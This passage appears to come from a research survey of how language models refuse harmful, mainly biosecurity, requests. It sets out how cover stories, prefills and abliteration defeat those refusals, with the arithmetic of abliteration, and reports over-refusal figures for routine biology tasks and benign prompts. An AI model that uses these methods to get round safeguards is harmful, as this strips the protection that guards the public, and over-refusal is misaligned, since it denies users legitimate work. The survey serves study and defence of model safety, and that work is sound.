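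The team ran the tasks on 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it use tools. All the models were closed and ran on their providers' services. The combinations refused between 1% and 62% of the concealed hazards and between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks, and nearly all of them refused the routine tasks more often. Those that refused more of one set also tended to refuse more of the other, with a correlation of 0.91, which suggests that the wording of a request triggered most refusals and the biology behind it had little effect.

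Most of the refusals came from the providers' filters. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks and the model itself declined only 4%. The study includes no open-weight models, but if they behave similarly, someone who downloads one and runs it without a filter would see very few refusals on tasks like these.

Wintermute and colleagues also asked the models to judge whether each task raised a biosecurity concern, instead of carrying it out. GPT-5.5 and Grok caught between 14.5% and 19.6% of the concealed hazards, up from 13%. In one set-up, however, GPT-5.5 itself rejected 20% of the routine tasks, so the added caution mostly affected legitimate work. These figures are uncertain because the filters blocked many requests before the model could judge them.

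A task in *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for models that can use tools, allows a rough comparison between open and closed models. The model has to get dangerous DNA sequences past the checks that suppliers run on orders, and the prompt was written to conceal this aim. Three closed models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, still refused every time. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the open-weight model Beam attempted the same kind of task and never refused.

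The comparison uses only ten DNA sequences, and hosted filters may have produced some of the closed models' refusals. But Beam refuses many biology requests when the danger is obvious, so the fact that it refused none here suggests that its training doesn't carry over well to tasks with a hidden purpose.

### Plain requests to open and closed models

An attacker needs a cover story only if the model would refuse the plain request. Marshall and colleagues measured how often models refuse plain requests. Their test has 398 prompts that a model should refuse to answer for the general public and 144 that it should answer. They gave each prompt ten times to 52 models, and three other models judged whether each answer contained what the user had asked for, but not whether it was accurate.

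Among the open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b had the highest refusal rate, at 47.1% of the prompts it should have refused. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6%, the lowest rate in the study, and answered 379 of the 398 prompts in most of its attempts. Closed models ranged from under 10% to 96.4%, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 the highest. Someone free to choose among the open-weight models would therefore seldom have needed a false cover story to get an answer, although the model that refused least might not give the best answer.

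Some newer open-weight models refuse more often. Reflection AI ran the same prompts on 13 open-weight models. Meta's Muse Glimmer refused 77.1% of the high-risk prompts, Beam 64.6% and gpt-oss-120b 61.3%, while the other ten refused 35.9% or less. The figure for gpt-oss-120b is 14 percentage points higher than Marshall and colleagues reported, probably because the judges and settings differed, so the two studies' scores aren't directly comparable. If open-weight models keep becoming more likely to refuse plain requests, attackers will have more reason to use cover stories.

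### Over-refusal of honest users

Developers could make false cover stories less useful by training models to give less weight to users' stated reasons, but honest users would then get less help with some legitimate requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strictest model that Marshall and colleagues tested, answered only 76.3% of the prompts it should have answered, while most models answered more than 98%. Most of the prompts it wrongly refused were harmless but borderline questions about sensitive subjects.

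In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, Patrick Boyle, one of the researchers behind BioSecBench-Refusal, describes what refusals are like for a working bioengineer: "my daily experience is one of frustration." In a user study, *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), every kind of refusal lowered people's opinion of the model compared with a full answer, and partial answers lowered it least. According to *RefusalBench* (2026), leading providers now compete openly on how rarely they refuse legitimate requests. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to let their models accept a plausible explanation for a request.

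Reflection AI's account of training Beam shows how hard it is to improve a model's handling of harmful and harmless requests at the same time. During reinforcement learning, the company used five harmful tasks for every harmless one. Correct handling of harmful requests improved by 8.3% relative to the earlier stage, but answers to harmless requests fell by 10.5%. The company then combined this model with another trained for general ability, which reversed much of the change. In the company's own tests, the released model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones.

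Beam's training included disguised harmful requests. The judge that scored the model's responses to them also had the original request, which showed what the user really wanted. In use, the model has only the disguised version. This kind of training can make the model more cautious about familiar disguises, but it can't supply the user's real intent when the disguise is unfamiliar.

Safety can improve with little loss of helpfulness. When Marshall and colleagues retested Gemini 3.1 Pro in July, its refusal rate on the high-risk prompts had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its rate on the benign ones had changed little. Nearly all its refusals now came from Google's service, whereas none had before. The improvement therefore came from a safeguard outside the model, and Google couldn't rely on such a safeguard to protect a downloaded copy.

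### What open weights add

Cover stories also work on hosted models, so open weights mainly give the attacker more attempts. Suppose a false story fails 80% of the time. If a provider suspends the account after three failures, the attacker's chance of success is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. With 20 private attempts on a downloaded copy, the chance is about 99%. These figures assume independent attempts, but the downloader can also try many different stories without anyone noticing.

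Attackers can also automate the writing of cover stories. Zeng and colleagues trained their own rewriting model because ordinary chat models often refused to help rephrase harmful requests. They note that someone who has a model without safeguards might not need to train one, and anyone can run such a model once its weights are public.

A downloaded model also doesn't change unless its user changes it, and a story that works on one copy will usually work on others. On hosted services, by contrast, the refusal rate on the high-risk biology prompts rose by 28 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and fell by 15 for GPT-5.5 between May and July, so an attacker can't count on a story that works one month still working the next.

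SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* argues that even the most robust safeguards on closed models offer little practical security while capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available. It estimates that closed models are only about four months ahead of open-weight models in capability.

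## Experiments with weight editing (abliteration)

After abliteration, a model can answer harmful requests without a cover story or prefill. The method came from research into what happens inside a model when it refuses.

### One direction in 13 chat models

A language model represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, which its layers update in turn. A direction is a pattern across those numbers that can be strong or weak in any given list. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues looked for a direction that controls refusal in 13 open-weight chat models. The models ranged from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families.

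The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. In every model, the researchers found a single direction that they could erase from the model's internal activity to reduce refusals, and the models then wrote unsafe answers. Adding the same direction during harmless requests made the models start refusing those too. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

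The tests of erasing and adding the direction together give good evidence that it controls refusal. Erasing it might stop refusals by damaging the model, but damage would not explain why adding it produces well-formed refusals. The same direction worked for every request in the test, so an attacker doesn't have to adapt the edit to each subject.

### A two-coordinate example

The arithmetic is easier to follow with two numbers in place of thousands. Suppose the refusal direction is r = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and the model refuses whenever its activity contains more than 3 units of r. A harmful request produces the activity x = (5, 5). The amount of r in it is

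x · r = 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7,

so the model refuses. A harmless request on the same subject produces (1.4, 0.2), which contains 1 unit of r, and the model answers it.

To erase the direction, the attacker subtracts whatever amount of r is present:

x′ = x − (x · r) r.

For the harmful request, this gives (5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The result is at right angles to r, with no component along it, so the model answers. In this example, what remains represents the subject of the request, which the model still needs to write a useful answer. Conversely, adding 6r to the harmless request's (1.4, 0.2) gives (5, 5), and the model refuses it.

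The example exaggerates how similar the two requests become. After the subtraction, both have exactly the same activity, (0.8, −0.6), because there is only one other dimension in which they could differ. A real model has thousands of dimensions, so an edited model may still represent a harmful request differently from a harmless one.

Subtracting the direction r while the model runs requires modified software. Arditi and colleagues showed that changing the weights once, so that no part of the model can add anything along r, has exactly the same effect. The edit requires examples of harmful requests but no harmful answers.

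### Results on HarmBench

The team tested the weight edit on six of the models with 159 HarmBench requests. After the edit, the three Qwen models (7, 14 and 72 billion parameters) gave harmful answers to 75–84% of the requests, compared with 7–9.5% before.

For Llama 2, the results depended on the system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the software places before the conversation. With Meta's default system prompt, which contains safety rules, the edited 7B model gave harmful answers to 22.6% of requests and the 70B model to 4.4%. Without it, the rates were 79.9% and 62.9%. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can leave out the system prompt, so the higher rates are the relevant ones for misuse. The system prompt still prevented most harmful answers after the edit had removed the refusal direction, which suggests that these models had some other way of refusing.

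Arditi and colleagues also tested whether a prompt attack affects the same direction. They took 128 harmful requests that Qwen 1.8B refused and added a string chosen to defeat refusal. Activation along the refusal direction fell to about the level seen with harmless requests, while a random string of the same length left it high. The test covered only one string and one small model, but Yang and colleagues later saw a refusal signal fade similarly under prefills. Prompt attacks may therefore weaken the same signal as weight edits, though a prompt attack affects one answer and a weight edit affects every answer.

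### One direction, several or a wider region

Arditi and colleagues describe their result as proof that such a direction exists, not as a careful account of how best to find it. Other researchers have since disputed whether refusal depends on only one direction.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) looked for a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some kinds were about safety, such as refusing hate speech or help with crime. Others involved requests that were too vague to answer or that called for abilities the model lacked. The team compared the directions using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Typical values were 0.4 to 0.6, or angles of roughly 53 to 66 degrees, and a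 few pairs were close to right angles.

If two directions of length 1 have a cosine of c, erasing one leaves

√(1 − c²)

of the other's length. For c = 0.5, that is 87%. On the geometry alone, then, removing one kind of refusal should leave most of the others nearly intact.

The models' behaviour only partly matched that prediction. Adding any of the 11 directions strongly enough made the models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless, and the choice of direction mainly changed the wording. One direction led the model to stress that it wasn't human, another produced short expressions of confusion, and others brought warnings about illegality or harm. The directions differed more when they were erased. Erasing the main safety direction sharply reduced refusals on safety grounds, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were too vague or beyond their abilities.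 On prompts from all the categories together, erasing a single category's direction usually reversed only a minority of refusals. Erasing a component that the categories shared, however, suppressed refusal broadly in all three models.

Two other papers also found a difference between safety refusals and other refusals. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) found that one direction was enough to control safety refusals in two small models, but even five directions failed to capture refusal in general. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that adding the direction specific to either safety refusals or refusals over missing knowledge made the model more likely to give that type of reason, although the paper illustrates this with a single matched pair of prompts.

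Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) pose a stronger challenge to the idea of a single refusal direction. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, they found "concept cones", which are cone-shaped families of directions that can each control refusal. They also found that changing one direction can alter the effect of another, even when the two are at right angles. Another proposal is that refusal occupies a curved region that no set of straight directions would describe properly, but *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* notes that only visualisations support this so far.

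There is now fairly strong evidence that refusal involves more than one pattern of activity, but much weaker evidence that an attacker has to remove more than one. Part of the disagreement comes from treating these as the same question. Removing one direction has often been enough to stop safety refusals, and an attacker who wants help with a weapon doesn't need the model to answer vague questions as well. The other patterns matter more to defenders, because a safeguard that protects a single direction could fail if several can do the same job.

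The geometry may also help explain why cover stories work. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* cites an analysis of Llama 3 8B that found one dominant direction governing refusal. The analysis also found smaller directions at right angles to it, including one for role-play, that adjusted the strength of refusal.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

Arditi and colleagues named the "refusal direction" for what it does, and they warn that it might actually represent harm or danger. In that case, an edited model would no longer distinguish dangerous requests from safe ones, whereas if the direction represented the decision to refuse, the model would still make the distinction but answer anyway.

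Most of the evidence supports the second account. *Minionese* describes an experiment by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found a harmfulness direction in the activity over the request and a refusal direction in the activity just after it. They changed each direction and found that the two have separable effects. Some attacks suppressed refusal while the model continued to represent the request as harmful. In the prefill and role-play experiments described earlier, harm signals also remained after the refusal signal had weakened. Still, the directions that attackers remove in practice may mix both signals, so an edit could also somewhat weaken a model's recognition of harm.

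The patterns behind refusal may predate refusal training. Kissane and colleagues (2024), cited by Joad and colleagues, found that base models already refuse a substantial number of requests, and that refusal directions from chat models also work in the base versions. This suggests that refusal training strengthens something the model learned from ordinary text. Similarly, Qi and colleagues found that base models seldom go on to help once an answer has opened with a refusal.

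### Differences between models

The success of an edit varies greatly from one model to another. In *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, Young (2025) tested four editing tools across 16 models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For eight of the models, Young counted how many of 100 harmful requests each still refused after editing with the same tool. Zephyr 7B refused 2, StableLM 2 12B refused 54, and the other six refused between 16 and 42. With only 100 requests per model, a difference such as 16 versus 25 refusals could be chance, but the gap between 2 and 54 is far too large for that.

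Zephyr's low count is weak evidence of how easily refusal can be removed from a model, because its developers trained it without an explicit safety goal and there was less refusal to remove. Young suggests that several stages of alignment training may spread refusal more widely through a model and make it harder to remove. The eight models don't show this clearly. Young classifies Mistral 7B and StableLM 2 as having the same type of training, but Mistral 7B kept 16 refusals and StableLM 2 kept 54.

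Predictions on harmless prompts changed most in the models that kept the most refusals (a correlation of 0.87), so a gentler edit doesn't explain their resistance. Perhaps refusal was harder to separate from everything else in those models. All the counts come from single runs and rely on a word list, which probably overstated refusal by counting answers that included a warning.

Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, looked for the cause of such differences in the training data. They compared versions of SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, whose pretraining handled harmful text differently. One version was trained on unfiltered text and another only on text that a classifier rated safe. Others added unsafe passages rewritten as educational material, labels marking harmful content, or example refusals. The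 last version combined all of these. The team gave each version 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts before and after suppressing a refusal direction. They suppressed it while the model ran, leaving the stored weights unchanged.

The version that combined everything lost the fewest refusals. The version with filtered and rewritten text, but no labels or example refusals, refused more harmful prompts than any other version before the edit, but lost many of those refusals afterward. A high refusal rate in an ordinary test therefore doesn't indicate that refusals will survive an edit.

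Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that training on refusals alone is the most fragile approach. Their six special versions don't test refusal training alone, because the ones trained on example refusals were also trained on filtered and rewritten text, and adding the refusals made the edit less effective. The results for models with ordinary safety training support the conclusion better. Standard SmolLM2 lost most of its resistance, and GLM-4 and Llama 3.3 also refused less, with the largest drop in Llama 3.3. The result for the combined recipe is promising, but it comes from 50 harmful prompts and one very small model.

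Qwen3 lost no refusals in this study. In Young's comparison, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model refused only 25 of 100 harmful requests after editing. The two studies used different methods and prompts, so Qwen3's apparent resistance to editing may only mean that this study's edit failed.

### Five pairs of older and newer models

If developers are getting better at protecting refusal, newer models should resist editing more than older ones. The developer of an optimisation-based edit has claimed that newer models do resist more, and that removing a direction no longer works well on the latest generation. Young tested this claim on five pairs of models in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*. In four pairs, the models had 22 to 32 billion parameters and were released 9 to 23 months apart. The fifth pair was two small Qwen models.

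Young edited every model with three direction-based methods and the small pair with a fourth. These methods remove one or more refusal directions. The optimisation-based edit adjusts parts of the model until their output on harmful requests resembles their output on harmless ones, without looking for a direction. Each method had the same budget of search trials and the same limit on how far it could change the model's responses to harmless prompts. Young then tested the edited models on 972 harmful prompts not used in the search and counted the refusals with an automatic judge, WildGuard.

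The table gives the percentage of prompts that the older and then the newer model refused. The direction-based figures are averages over the methods.

| Pair, older to newer | No edit | Direction-based edits | Optimisation-based edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B to Qwen3.8-27B | 76.8 to 89.9 | 31.3 to 42.1 | 6.1 to 40.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B to Gemma-4-31B | 88.3 to 89.3 | 61.4 to 66.1 | 26.6 to 0.6 |
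| OLMo-2-32B to Olmo-3.1-32B | 83.2 to 84.1 | 21.5 to 58.3 | 13.3 to 10.8 |
| Mistral Small 2409 to 3.2 | 55.7 to 73.6 | 14.5 to 13.2 | 4.9 to 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3.5-4B | 72.1 to 88.5 | 24.8 to 42.1 | 4.7 to 18.9 |

After direction-based editing, the newer model's refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point below the older model's to 37 points above it. After the optimisation-based edit, it ranged from 26 points below to 34 points above. No newer model in the four larger pairs kept more refusal than its predecessor under every method. The newer OLMo model fits the developer's claim best, because it resisted the direction-based edits far more than its predecessor did but did not resist the optimisation-based one. In the larger Qwen pair, by contrast, the biggest increase from the older model to the newer one came after the optimisation-based edit, which was supposed to cope with newer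 models.

### Why removal has not become uniformly harder

Some of the increases were already present in the unedited models. Before editing, the newer Mistral model refused 18 points more than the older one. After direction-based editing of both, it refused slightly less, so the edits removed more refusal from the newer model. In the two Qwen pairs, the increase from the older to the newer model was about the same before and after direction-based editing, which gives little sign of extra resistance.

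Chance also plays a large part, because the search for a good edit is partly random. Young repeated the search on the small pair with a different random starting point, and the remaining refusal changed in all ten combinations of model and method, by as much as 25 points. The 14-point increase after the optimisation-based edit disappeared completely. From these repeats, Young estimated a standard deviation of 9.2 points for a single run. A comparison between two models involves two runs, so its standard deviation is

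9.2 × √2 ≈ 13 points,

and a difference has to exceed about 26 points, or two standard deviations, before it stands out from the noise.

Only 5 of the 16 individual comparisons in the larger pairs passed that mark, four of them increases and one a decrease. Young ran each search on those pairs only once, so the estimate assumes that large models vary from run to run as much as small ones. Under a second model of the variation, the only change averaged over methods that still stood out was the OLMo increase after direction-based editing. Across the four larger pairs, the average increase after direction-based editing was 12.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval of −13.9 to 39.5.

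The choice of prompts could even reverse a comparison between models. Young compiled 200 of the 972 prompts, all requests for malicious code, and the other 772 came from public test sets. After direction-based editing, the newer Gemma model's refusal rate was 49 percentage points higher than its predecessor's on the code prompts but 7 points lower on the public ones.

A model can also appear resistant because the edit failed. After one direction-based edit, the newer Gemma refused 90.1% of the prompts, slightly more than with no edit, but after the optimisation-based edit it refused only 0.6%. Direction-based methods may have trouble with the Gemma and OLMo models partly because these models rescale each component's output in a way that restores some of the removed direction. When Young corrected one method for this, refusals fell in all four of those models, and by more in the newer model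 of each pair. Some of the newer models' apparent resistance therefore came from a mismatch between the edit and the models' design, which a determined attacker could correct.

Attackers can remove more refusals than Young's own edits did. Young also tested versions of the same models that other people had edited and published. One version of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4% of the prompts, compared with 14.0% for the best of Young's edits. For Olmo-3.1-32B, the strongest example of a newer model that resists editing, the figures were 0.7% and 10.8%. The published versions differed more from the original models than Young's did, but their ordinary abilities changed little.

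Developers may still have made some models harder to edit. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* mentions an experiment on a small OLMo 2 model in which training with more varied refusal openings made removing a single direction less effective. Later layers may also compensate for the missing signal. Young measured neither effect in the five pairs, which also differ in size, design and training data, so the causes remain unknown.

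### The largest models

Larger models were not consistently more resistant to editing in the tests by Arditi and colleagues, which included some of the largest models edited under controlled conditions. With no system prompt, the edit succeeded on 79.9% of requests for Llama 2 7B, 61.0% for the 13B model and 62.9% for the 70B. For Qwen, the rate was 74.8% at both 7 and 14 billion parameters and 79.2% at 72 billion. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* also cites a test of one direction-based method on 24 open models, in which the effect varied by model but did not depend on size. The best predictors were the type of safety training and the model's design.

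These results leave out most of the strongest open-weight models. Arditi and colleagues caution that their finding may not hold for larger models, and Joad and colleagues make no claim about models with 70 billion parameters or more. Young's 2025 comparison covered models of up to 14 billion parameters, and the later one up to 32 billion. Neither included a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. Many of the largest open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, have this design. These three are also reasoning models, and Young switched reasoning off in the later study, although a model's written reasoning can lead it back to a refusal.

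For models of this kind, most claims of success come from the developers of editing tools and the people who publish edited models. The developer of the optimisation-based edit reports that it works better than removing a direction on gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two models, but no independent researcher has reviewed the result. Such reports can be hard to reproduce even on mid-sized models. The publisher of one edited version of Qwen3.8-27B reported no refusals on 100 test prompts. Young tried the same method twice with default settings and still got 59 and 63 refusals.

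## How useful the answers are once refusals are gone

A model that has stopped refusing may still give wrong answers, and its correct answers may contain nothing the person could not have found elsewhere. Attack success rates mostly measure whether the model refuses. Suppose an attack gets answers to 90 of 100 harmful requests, half of those answers are correct, and one in five of the correct answers contains something the attacker could not have found with a search engine. The success rate is 90%, but the attacker gains from only 9 of the 100 requests.

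### How judges err

Even judging automatically whether a model refused is harder than it looks. In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) collected more than 7,000 human judgements of models' answers to unsafe requests and compared several kinds of automatic judge with them. They counted an answer as compliance if it contained substantial content that directly helped with the request, even if it began with an apology or included a warning. They counted an answer as a refusal if it began with agreement but then supplied nothing.

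The usual measure of how well a judge matches people is Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of answers on which the judge and the person agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in the proportions they actually used. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* cites figures from SORRY-Bench for agreement with human labels, with a kappa of 0.37 for word lists, 0.61 for the judge WildGuard, and about 0.81 for language models fine-tuned for the task. Xie and colleagues found that fine-tuned judges with 7 billion parameters did about as well as much larger general-purpose models.

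A word list's kappa of 0.37 measures how far its agreement with a person exceeds chance, not the share of answers it labels correctly. Suppose the word list and the person each label 80% of answers as refusals. They would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, of answers by chance, so 80% agreement gives a kappa of (0.80 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.37. If each labeled half the answers as refusals, the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.6.

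Word lists are less accurate on edited models, which often answer in full but still include a warning learned in earlier training. When Young checked 900 answers from abliterated models, a word list counted 72.2% as answered and a trained classifier counted 95.7%. Most disagreements were over answers with a disclaimer.

In the later study of older and newer models, the word list and WildGuard disagreed on 8% of the unedited models' answers and 28% of the edited models' answers, and their kappa fell from 0.73 to 0.39. Over whole answers, the word list counted 39.9% of the edited models' responses as refusals, while WildGuard counted 31.5%. When the word list was applied to only the first 100 tokens, the averages nearly matched. But on a typical model the two figures still differed by 7 percentage points, and the word list's figure was higher on some models and lower on others, so a researcher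 can't correct it by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

Nobody has checked which judge is right on these edited models. WildGuard and a second model judge agreed closely (a kappa of 0.82), but two judges can make the same mistakes. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* cites a hand-checked sample in which a model judge mistook answers surrounded by disclaimers for refusals. About two-thirds of the non-refusing responses were cut off at the study's 512-token limit, so the judges had to decide whether the model had helped without seeing the end of its answer.

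### Convincing answers and correct ones

Souly and colleagues built StrongREJECT because they thought that many attacks reported as successful stopped a model from refusing but did not produce useful answers. Their judge therefore rates how specific and convincing an answer is, as well as whether the model refused.

A weak answer to a harmful request might come from a half-suppressed refusal. To show that the attacks themselves were causing the poor answers, the researchers also tried them on models that had no refusals to suppress. They also applied the attacks to ordinary exam questions from MMLU, a test covering dozens of academic subjects, and scores fell there too. The attacks therefore probably make models worse at answering harmful questions as well.

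StrongREJECT doesn't measure whether a harmful answer is true, so a confident, detailed and wrong set of instructions would score well on both of its ratings. Most human raters lack the expertise to check a weapon design, and a model judge may lack it too. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) add that a score for the attacked model means little without knowing how well the same model would have done if it had never learned to refuse.

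### The jailbreak tax

Nikolić and colleagues got round both difficulties by making models refuse questions with known answers. They took a model that could do school mathematics, taught it to refuse mathematics, attacked it, and marked the answers it then gave. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that the attack loses:

tax = (original accuracy − accuracy under attack) / original accuracy.

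If a model originally solved 90% of the problems and solves 45% under attack, the tax is 50%. The accuracy under attack counts only the questions the model answered, so refusals don't raise the tax.

The team used 1,000 grade-school mathematics problems, a set of harder competition problems, and 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity. They made three sizes of Llama 3.1 refuse questions on these subjects, either with a system prompt or by fine-tuning on refusals. The system prompt made the 70B model refuse 99.6% of the grade-school problems, and fine-tuning made it refuse 95.5%.

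Refusals that researchers have just taught a model might be shallower than those from a developer's own safety training. To test the developer's refusals, the team reworded math problems to seem to be about dangerous things, such as counting bombs. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of these. The rewording could also have made the problems harder to solve, so the researchers reworded each one again with harmless but equally odd objects, such as unicorns, and kept only the problems that the model solved in that version.

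All eight attacks got past the refusals of the models that had learned to refuse mathematics. Some barely reduced the models' original accuracy, but the worst removed 92% of it (a relative drop, not 92 percentage points). An attack's success at getting an answer was therefore a poor guide to the answer's quality.

Some attacks remove refusals with almost no loss of accuracy. If refusal training had damaged the model's knowledge, no attack could have restored its accuracy, so most of the loss seen with other attacks must come from what those attacks do to the model or to the question.

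The largest losses came from attacks that rewrite the request heavily. One of these uses a second model to reword the request repeatedly, with techniques such as fictional scenes, role-play and emotional appeals, until the target complies. False cover stories rely on the same techniques, so they may cause similar losses. Adding one untrue sentence to an otherwise unchanged question would probably cause a much smaller loss than wrapping the question in a new story at each attempt, but the study didn't test this. It also didn't test prefills or abliteration, though one of its eight attacks was fine-tuning that undid the refusals the model had been taught.

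Other evidence is mixed on how much capability models lose when an attack removes their refusals. AgentHarm (Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) found little loss when attacked models carried out multi-step tasks with tools, but it tested only one attack.

### Capability loss under prefilling

Struppek and colleagues measured how prefilling affects performance on two ordinary tests: MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. They compared each model's scores with and without a prefill at the start of every answer. Because the tests required a lot of computing, they covered only gpt-oss-120b and the two Qwen3-Next models.

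Prefill attacks on gpt-oss-120b achieved their high success rates by skipping its reasoning stage, which also made the model much less capable. Without a prefill, it solved 96.2% of the MATH-500 problems. Almost every prefill strategy that skipped the reasoning lowered that score by 10 to 54 percentage points, to about 42% in the worst case. On GPQA Diamond, the average loss was 14.8 points.

The two Qwen3-Next models lost little or nothing on MATH-500 under most strategies, and a few prefills slightly raised their scores. The exceptions were mainly prefills that broke up the text, which also tended to have low success rates. Scores on the science questions mostly held but fell under some strategies. Prefilling itself therefore does little harm to a model that can still reason, and the large losses came from cutting out the reasoning.

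An attacker can reduce that loss by tailoring the prefill to the model. The prefill that the team tailored to gpt-oss-120b kept the reasoning in place and succeeded on 92.2% of the ClearHarm requests, while lowering scores by only 4.8 points in mathematics and 4.1 in science. It also produced longer harmful answers, averaging about 2,900 tokens compared with 1,750 for the general-purpose prefills. Length is a poor measure of quality, but an answer of thousands of tokens is at least more than nominal compliance.

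Struppek and colleagues argue that the loss of reasoning often won't matter, because many harmful requests ask for facts. That is reasonable for the requests they used, which were mostly general questions. The argument is less convincing for requests that involve calculation, planning or working out why an attempt failed, because a model that has lost half its score in mathematics would probably do badly on them.

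### Prefilled and abliterated answers compared

The same team also compared answers from prefilled models with those from abliterated versions of the same models. For each ClearHarm request, they took the answer from each side that their two judges rated most helpful, favouring longer answers. GPT-5.2 then compared the two for clarity, completeness and depth, once in each order, since a model judge may favour whichever answer it reads first.

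For gpt-oss-120b, GPT-5.2 rated the prefilled answer better than the abliterated one in 86.9% of cases. For Qwen3-Next, it rated the abliterated answer better in 85.8% of cases for the Instruct version and 92.2% for the Thinking version. A prefill tailored to the Thinking version raised the prefilled answer's share to 28.5%, but GPT-5.2 still rated the abliterated answer better far more often.

The researchers call this comparison preliminary, and its design favours prefilling. The abliterated models had five attempts at each request, while the prefilled answers came from a much larger pool. Abliteration still did better on both Qwen3-Next models, which makes that result more convincing. The gpt-oss-120b result is weaker because some of prefilling's advantage may have come from the larger pool. It also depends on the edited version the team tested, and a better edit might have performed better.

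The gpt-oss-120b results also show why one measure of quality isn't enough. Skipping the reasoning made the model much worse at mathematics, but GPT-5.2 preferred its harmful answers to those of the abliterated model. The harmful requests may have needed little reasoning, or abliteration may have done more damage than skipping the reasoning. GPT-5.2 didn't check whether either answer was correct, so it may also have favored answers that were fluent but wrong.

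### Capability loss after abliteration

A bad weight edit damages every answer the model gives afterwards. Young's 2025 comparison measured this damage on three models, each edited with three tools. The table gives the percentage of grade-school math problems that each model solved before and after editing.

| Model | No edit | Lowest score after editing | Highest score after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
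| DeepSeek 7B | 44.6 | 40.1 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.5 | 47.6 | 48.4 |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 70.9 | 52.1 | 72.4 |

Only Yi's 18.8-point fall is clearly too large to be chance. The same model's 1.5-point rise is within the margin of error. Scores on tests of general knowledge and common sense changed by less than 2 points for every model and tool.

Mathematics may suffer more because one wrong step spoils the final answer. Young suggests that the parts of a model that handle refusal may also overlap with those that handle mathematics. The Yi results support this only weakly, because two of the three tools left the model's mathematics almost unchanged. However, those two may have removed fewer refusals, and Young counted the remaining refusals only for the tool that harmed the model's mathematics.

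*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* reports mostly small losses in ability after weight editing. Young gave 42 edited models five tests covering knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and programming, and their average scores changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 percentage points. For the four published edits that removed more refusal than Young's own, average scores stayed within one percentage point of the original models' scores.

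Some of the edits were far more damaging. The method that Young corrected for the Gemma and OLMo models cut the average score by 21.4 points for Gemma-4-31B and by 8.1 points for the older OLMo model. Gemma-4-31B also lost 53 points on one programming test. An attacker who hit this problem could switch to the optimisation-based edit, which removed nearly all of Gemma-4-31B's refusals and lowered its average score by no more than 4.2 points, the largest average loss that edit caused in any of the 42 models.

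The usual safeguard against such damage didn't work well. Young's search rejected edits that changed the model's first token too much on harmless prompts, but the size of that change was almost uncorrelated with the loss of ability (−0.03). A model can begin an answer exactly as before and go wrong fifty tokens later. A measure that covered whole answers tracked the loss more closely, with a correlation of −0.48.

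Editing can also make a model more useful to people with harmless requests. On 350 harmless prompts, many of which resemble harmful ones, refusals fell significantly in 41 of the 42 edited models. But standard tests may miss some side effects. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* cites a 2026 study by Fafuła in which removing refusal made models' decisions more optimistic on a task they had never refused.

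### Dangerous knowledge and model size

If abliteration leaves a model's abilities mostly intact, the danger of removing its refusals depends on the knowledge it contains. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this danger in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, using Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. They define the safety gap as the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them.

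A direct test would pose realistic questions about weapons and check the answers against an expert's. The researchers knew of no such test, and publishing one could itself be dangerous. They multiplied two easier measurements instead:

effective dangerous capability = compliance rate × accuracy.

The compliance rate came from open-ended harmful questions, 283 of them on biological weapons, with the StrongREJECT judge deciding whether the model had complied. Accuracy came from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of related but harmless knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The model's answer was whichever of the four options it gave the highest probability, so the test could measure its knowledge even if it would have refused to answer.

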